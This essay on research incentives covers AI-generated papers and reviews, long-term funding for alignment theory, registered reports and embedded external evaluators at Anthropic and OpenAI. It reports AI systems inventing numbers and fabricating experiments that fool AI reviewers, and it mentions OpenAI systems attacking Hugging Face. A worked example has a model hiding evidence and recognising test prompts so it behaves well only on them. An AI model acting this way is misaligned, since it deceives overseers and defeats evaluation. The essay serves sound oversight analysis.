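In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker responds to a bonus. Smaldino and McElreath showed in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016) that research can get worse even if nobody responds to incentives. Their model simulates a population of laboratories that test hypotheses, most of which are false.

Each laboratory has a level of effort, e, and a power, W, which is its chance of detecting a true effect. Its chance of mistaking a false hypothesis for a true one is

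α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

More effort lowers α but reduces the number of studies a laboratory completes. Laboratories earn credit mainly by publishing positive results. From time to time, an old laboratory closes, and a successful one founds a new laboratory that copies its methods with small random changes.

Two hypothetical laboratories each have a 0.8 chance of detecting a true effect (their power), in a field where one hypothesis in ten is true. The careful laboratory has an effort of 75, which gives it a false positive rate (α) of 0.05. It completes 62 studies in the time the careless one completes 100, and gets about 5 correct positive results and 3 false ones. The careless laboratory has an effort of 1 and an α of 0.67, so it gets 8 correct positive results and 60 false ones. If journals can't distinguish correct results from false ones, the careless laboratory publishes more than eight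 times as many papers, and its methods spread.

In the simulations, effort fell to the lowest level allowed. Having laboratories repeat each other's studies slowed the decline but didn't stop it, even with heavy penalties for results that failed to replicate. This could happen even if every scientist in the model was honest and believed in the methods they had learned.

The model shows that this process can happen under its assumptions. It doesn't measure how far the process has gone in any real field, and its simulated laboratories produce true or false findings, not explanations. The closest equivalent of a false finding in AI is probably crediting a new design with an improvement that came from better tuning. AI research has a check that the simulated laboratories lack, because engineers tend to notice when a method they adopt doesn't work, but there is no such check on a wrong explanation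 of a method that works.

### Papers and reviews written by AI

AI systems can now produce papers much faster than people can. In the model by Liu and colleagues, authors may write for acceptance and reviewers may rely on quick signals. The speed of AI matters in this model partly because the two groups can change their behavior at different speeds. An author's advantage from writing for acceptance is α + βy, where y is the share of reviews that rely on quick signals. (This α is unrelated to the error rate above.) A reviewer's advantage from relying on those signals is γ + κx, where x is the share of authors writing for acceptance.

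Suppose α = −0.2, β = 0.5, γ = −0.3 and κ = 0.5. These values are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Authors then gain by writing for acceptance once more than 40% of reviews are quick, and reviewers gain by reviewing quickly once more than 60% of authors write for acceptance. If both shares start at 50%, more authors begin writing for acceptance while more reviewers begin reading carefully. If authors change faster, their share passes 60% before the share of quick reviews falls below 40%, and both shares then rise. If reviewers change faster, both shares eventually fall. AI tools that speed up authors more than careful reviewers could therefore decide the outcome.

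Liu and colleagues also collect evidence about particular systems. Beel and colleagues tested the AI Scientist, a program from the company Sakana that plans and runs experiments and writes the paper. Five of its twelve experiments failed because of coding errors, and four of the seven papers it completed contained wrong or invented numbers. The AI Scientist dates from 2024, so its coding errors are a poor guide to how well the much stronger models of late 2026 code.

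A result more likely to last comes from Luo and colleagues, who had an auditor look for hidden faults in AI-generated research, such as choosing a favourable benchmark after seeing the scores. The auditor was right 53.7% of the time when given only the finished paper and 81.5% when also given records of the work. Better writing won't make such faults easier to detect and may make them harder to detect, so reviewers have good reason to ask for the records.

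Automated reviewers also have weaknesses. In the BadScientist study, AI agents wrote papers about experiments that had never taken place, and AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of them. Some reviewers raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still gave it a passing score. In a separate study of 139 Austrian grant proposals, human judges were more likely to choose proposals that people had rated as novel, but GPT-4o wasn't. Both studies tested only certain reviewers, and the BadScientist papers were designed to fool them, so the results don't show that AI has lowered the quality of what conferences accept.

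Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. This is their judgement of the field, not a measurement of research quality. If they are right, AI will make it much easier to raise a benchmark score but will help less with deciding which explanation is worth testing. The division isn't exact, because a computer can check a mathematical proof, and AI can run the experiments that test an explanation once someone has proposed it.

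AI could change which kind of work is worth more if it speeds up one more than the other. In the earlier invented example, eight patches in 24 months were worth 6.4 and one theory project was worth 8. If AI cut the time for a patch from three months to one and did nothing for theory, the patches would be worth 19.2, assuming there were still enough useful faults to fix, and even a funder with no bias toward quick results would choose them. If AI also made theory three times as fast, the same 24 months would allow three theory projects worth 24 in total, and theory would again be worth more.

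## Longer funding, different publication rules and outside assessors

In the invented example, a review at month 12 led researchers to choose patches even though they and their funder thought the theory was the better bet. The obvious remedy is to schedule the review later. The best evidence on whether this works comes from biology, where one funder gave scientists years of freedom and another expected them to deliver what they had promised.

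### Howard Hughes investigators

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared the careers of scientists under two kinds of funding. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, funds people and lets them choose their projects. Its appointments lasted five years and were renewable, and scientists who were not renewed got about two more years of support while they looked for other funding. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, mostly paid for specific projects lasting three to five years. Applicants had to say in advance what they would deliver, and the agency was unforgiving at renewal if a project had failed.

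The institute appoints scientists who are already successful, so comparing them with average NIH grantees would have shown little. Azoulay and colleagues instead compared 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career awards. They used each scientist's record to estimate the chance of a Howard Hughes appointment, and gave more weight to prizewinners with a higher chance. They then compared how much each group had changed. For example, if investigators went from two highly cited papers to five after their appointment, while similar prizewinners went from two to three over the same years, the researchers would attribute two extra papers to the appointment.

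By this method, an appointment increased a scientist's output of papers by 39% and of papers in the most-cited 1% by 96%. Investigators also moved into subjects new to them, judging by the keywords on their papers. They had more failures too, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited paper from before the appointment, after adjusting for the papers' ages.

Azoulay and colleagues took the failures as a sign that investigators were choosing riskier projects. That is plausible, but total output also rose by 39%, so failures made up about the same share of it as they would have otherwise. The new keywords and the near doubling of top papers are better evidence that the scientists were working differently.

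Selection is the main problem. The institute's panels may have spotted promise that doesn't appear in a publication record, such as an experiment that was about to work, and no weighting of the records can correct for that. The move into new subjects doesn't rule this out, because a good panel would choose scientists who were about to enter a promising field.

The appointment brought money and prestige as well as the longer deadline. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang checked the effect of prestige in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (2014) by counting citations to papers that investigators had published before their appointment. The institute's support couldn't have improved those papers, and their citations rose only slightly and briefly. Prestige therefore probably explains little of the 96%. The effect of the extra money is harder to separate from the effect of the freedom to use it.

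Even with these doubts, the study is fairly good evidence that funding terms change what scientists attempt. It is consistent with the finding that structural genomics groups, which had less reason to race for publication, were more careful with important proteins. But neither study measured understanding.

### Alignment theory at MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had as much freedom from deadlines as almost any group in AI, and its donors didn't expect a product. It spent much of the 2010s on mathematical questions about how a very capable agent should reason, such as what probability it should give to a statement it can't yet prove. After 2018, MIRI kept most of its new research private, partly out of concern that publishing it could speed up dangerous AI.

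At the end of 2020, MIRI reported limited progress on the research its leaders had been most excited about, begun in 2017. They were already looking for more promising paths. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that the organisation's top priority was now public communication and policy change. MIRI still supported some technical research, but it had become "increasingly pessimistic" that anyone would solve the alignment problem in time, and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. A few months later it parted with the team that worked on the mathematics of agents.

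According to a footnote to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of MIRI's leading figures, were even more pessimistic. They believed that people shouldn't attempt technical alignment at their current level of ability, but should first find a way to become more intelligent, perhaps by uploading their minds to computers, and leave alignment to these smarter successors.

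MIRI doesn't seem to have changed course because it ran out of money. In December 2024 it had just over two years of reserves, more than it usually had when it held fundraisers, and it dropped its plan for what would have been its first formal fundraiser since 2019 (MIRI, 2024). Those reserves may have lasted longer because MIRI had cut back its research by then. But an organisation desperate for money is unlikely to have gone five years without a formal fundraiser.

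This supports the difficulty explanation, but MIRI's leaders said only that the theory wouldn't be ready soon enough, not that it was impossible. So they were working to a forecast deadline, much as Google DeepMind's interpretability team was. MIRI's deadline came from the expected arrival of powerful AI, and its donors' patience couldn't remove it.

MIRI's methods might also explain the slow progress. It was a small organisation with an unusual approach, and keeping results private gave outsiders fewer chances to find mistakes. The Howard Hughes biologists had long deadlines too, but they could learn from an experiment within months that an idea was wrong. Tolerating failure is probably more useful when researchers can tell that they have failed. MIRI's theories concerned agents that nobody had built, so few experiments could show whether the theories were wrong.

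### New money for theory

Other funders have put more into alignment theory since MIRI turned away from it. The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025, offering grants of up to £1 million and access to computing power. It invited applications from complexity theorists, economists and cognitive scientists as well as AI researchers. By February 2026 the fund stood at £27 million and was supporting about 60 projects in eight countries. Some of the money comes from AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

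Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million for a programme called Safeguarded AI. The original plan was to describe mathematically the setting in which an AI system would act and the limits on its actions, then check a proof that each proposed action stayed within those limits. An operator could then use an AI system to help run an electricity grid, for instance, without understanding how it chose its actions. In late 2025, ARIA dropped a large contract for developing specialised AI systems and concentrated on the mathematical tools, because general-purpose AI models were improving quickly.

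If this works, it will produce guarantees more than explanations. A guarantee would cover any system that passed the check, whatever was happening inside it, like the proof that protects an image classifier against small alterations. It would be only as reliable as the description of the grid.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, is trying more directly to predict how networks behave. Its researchers want to calculate a network's average behaviour from its weights, at least as accurately as they could by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computing. This could matter most for rare failures. If a model fails on one input in a million, a tester who tries 10,000 random inputs has a 99% chance of seeing no failure. A calculation from the weights might reveal the failure without anyone finding an input that causes it.

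The center is still far from doing this for large models. In January 2026 it published AlgZoo, a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, trained on simple tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. The center's researchers could fully explain only some of the very smallest networks. A leading language model has at least hundreds of millions of times as many parameters, so the work is very hard even with a patient funder.

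It's too early to say whether the British programmes will do better. Neither has a comparison group on shorter grants, so it will be hard to tell how much of any success came from longer funding and how much from choosing good researchers.

### Accepting a paper before anyone knows the result

Journals, like funders, can change what researchers are rewarded for. In a registered report, authors send a journal their question and methods before collecting the data. Reviewers can ask for changes. Once they are satisfied, the journal promises to publish the results whatever they are, provided the authors follow the plan. Authors then don't have to hide a disappointing result, or search the data for a better one, to get published.

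*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers chosen at random. The first hypothesis was confirmed in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% is too high to be a fair record of what psychologists tried. If t is the share of hypotheses that are true, and W and α are again a study's power and false positive rate, as in the model of competing laboratories, the share of positive results should be

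Wt + α(1 − t)

If studies detect 80% of true effects, no more than 80% of their results can be positive, even if every hypothesis is true. The registered reports' rate of 44% positive results is much easier to believe. If those studies detected 90% of true effects (W = 0.9) and had a false positive rate of 5% (α = 0.05), they would produce that rate if about 46% of their hypotheses were true.

Many of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, which might have made negative results more likely. But even among the 30 that tested new ideas, only half confirmed the first hypothesis. Psychologists may also choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt. Since they chose the format themselves, this could explain some of the difference, but the preference would have to be very strong to explain all of it.

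A high rate of negative results doesn't by itself show that research is good. Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021) tested quality more directly by asking 353 researchers to judge 29 registered reports and 57 comparable papers. On a scale from −4 to +4, the registered reports scored about one point higher for the rigour of their methods and analysis. The difference in creativity was small and could have been due to chance, so there was no sign that planning in advance had made the work less creative. Authors had chosen the format here too, so the difference in rigour may partly reflect careful researchers being more likely to choose it.

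Machine-learning researchers tried something similar at a workshop of the 2020 NeurIPS conference. They submitted a hypothesis and an experimental plan without results, and reviewers chose among the proposals. Researchers whose proposals were accepted then ran the experiments and reported the results. Nobody appears to have compared these papers systematically with ordinary ones, so machine learning has no figures comparable to psychology's 44% and 96%. The researchers who volunteered for an experimental workshop were probably not typical anyway.

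The format doesn't suit all AI research equally well. Inventing a new method may take dozens of failed versions that nobody could have planned, and when an experiment takes only an afternoon, reviewers can't be sure that the authors haven't already seen the result. But the format would suit a test of an existing explanation very well. The MIT researchers who added noise to batch normalization could have described their three networks in advance, along with what the old explanation predicted for each. Reviewers could have seen that the experiment was worth doing whatever the result, and the researchers wouldn't have needed a theorem or a higher score to get the paper accepted.

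*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal that opened in 2022, accepts submissions all year rather than setting a deadline. Its reviewers consider whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested, so a paper doesn't need to beat the best existing score to be accepted.

Rolling review should make it easier for authors to do one more check before submitting. If major conferences have deadlines about four months apart, an author who needs three more weeks for a check may have to skip it or wait four months to submit. At a journal with rolling review, the same check delays submission by three weeks. A rival could still publish first, though, and a student about to apply for jobs still has a deadline.

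It is unknown whether authors use the time for checking. No published study seems to have measured whether the journal's papers are easier to reproduce than conference papers, or more likely to explain a result. Such a study would have to account for selection, since authors with careful but unexciting work have good reason to prefer a journal that doesn't require work to be exciting.

### METR's staff at Anthropic

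AI companies can also let outsiders check their work. Until recently, outsiders often tested a finished model shortly before its release, which left them very little time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that a model can do harm inside the company long before its release, and that the danger depends on the company's monitoring as well as on the model. Testing the final version couldn't have caught the fault that led OpenAI's systems to attack Hugging Face, because the fault arose much earlier in development. As an assessor, Apollo has an interest in getting more access, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

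In October 2026 Anthropic brought in assessors from the nonprofit METR whose work isn't tied to a launch. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the team was getting "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave the six team members equipment and desks. Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess, and that it wanted them to understand its systems about as well as it does.

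*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require the team to remove some sensitive information. Earlier terms were stricter. Anthropic could have blocked all of METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covered part of the company's August report, but it removed nothing.

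The better terms led to more redaction because they gave the assessors more confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. Jurkovic and colleagues had worked only from a written report, while the later team saw a lot of private data.

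METR has the right to reveal that Anthropic made redactions and whether METR's own findings depended on the redacted material. Readers can therefore tell that they are taking some of the conclusions on trust, although they still can't check them.

The arrangement didn't stop METR from disagreeing with its host, Anthropic. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by then.

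### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get employee-like access at OpenAI too. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, lists four organisations. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

| Assessor | What it examines | Particular terms |
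|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months. Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and gaming of scores | Six weeks. Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
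| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publishes some findings |

Transluce describes its terms in the most detail, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The nonprofit takes no payment, though OpenAI pays for computing. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted report. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

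Critics made the same complaint about the whole programme. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the staff's internal messages. She said employees help assessors find their blind spots. Apollo has to go through OpenAI before talking to staff OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

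Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them. He agreed that the programme fell short of Altman's promise, and thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Goodfire may therefore be the least independent of the four assessors, but its work is the most likely to explain a fault, because its researchers will be studying what happens inside the models.

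The others are not bound by the release date, but they still depend on the company. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a larger assessment in early 2027, and an assessor who wants to be invited back has some reason to be tactful. The right to publish refusals and redactions counters this pressure, since outsiders would notice if an assessor suddenly went silent. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

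These assessments also differ from DARPA's shared evaluations of speech recognition, in which every group took the same test. Each assessor at OpenAI addresses a different question, and METR addresses another at Anthropic. Readers may learn about one company from these reports, but they won't be able to use them to rank several.

### How an assessor can expose a patch without explaining the fault

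Suppose a company finds that its model hides evidence on 20 of 200 test prompts. It trains the model not to do this, and the same 200 prompts then produce no failures. An outside assessor writes 200 new prompts in different words and finds 14 failures. Training cut the failure rate from 10% to zero on the company's prompts, but the rate is 7% on the new ones. The assessor can tell from this that the fix was mostly a patch, even without knowing why the model hides evidence.

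Two explanations would fit these numbers. The model may have learned to recognise the company's prompts and behave well only on those, or the new prompts may be more likely to trigger the failure. If the second explanation is right, the version from before the fix should fail on well over 10% of the new prompts. An assessor with access to that version could test this in a day. If the earlier version failed on only 10%, the assessor could try to weaken the fixed model's recognition of tests, as Anthropic's researchers did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and see whether failures reappeared on the old prompts. That would be research into causes, which takes more access than checking a claim and usually more time.

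METR will be able to sample versions of the model from different points in OpenAI's training run, which might show when a fault appeared. To show which part of the training caused it, someone would probably have to retrain the model with that part changed, which would be very expensive for OpenAI's largest run.

Checking an argument can leave even more about a model unexplained. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, might automate AI research with catastrophic results. METR judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. The review was useful because readers would otherwise have relied on a weak argument. But a company can fix an argument by adding evidence it already has or by claiming less, and neither fix teaches anyone more about the model.

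Access to everything a company knows wouldn't solve this, because the company may not understand its model either. Much of the private evidence in the October assessment had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of verifying safety claims, because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute and there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. A model that does well on a company's alignment tests may just have learned to do well on them. Cotra, who works at METR, would prefer assessors to form their own hypotheses, look for many kinds of evidence and publish as much of it as they can, "like doing science".

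She wants companies to publish enough detail for their competitors to try the same methods and find out whether they work on other models. That would be a good test of an explanation, since one that held only for its inventor's model might only describe that model. Redaction does the most harm to this kind of testing. Anthropic withheld evidence because it could help its competitors, and some of the details that would let a rival test an explanation could also help it build a stronger model.
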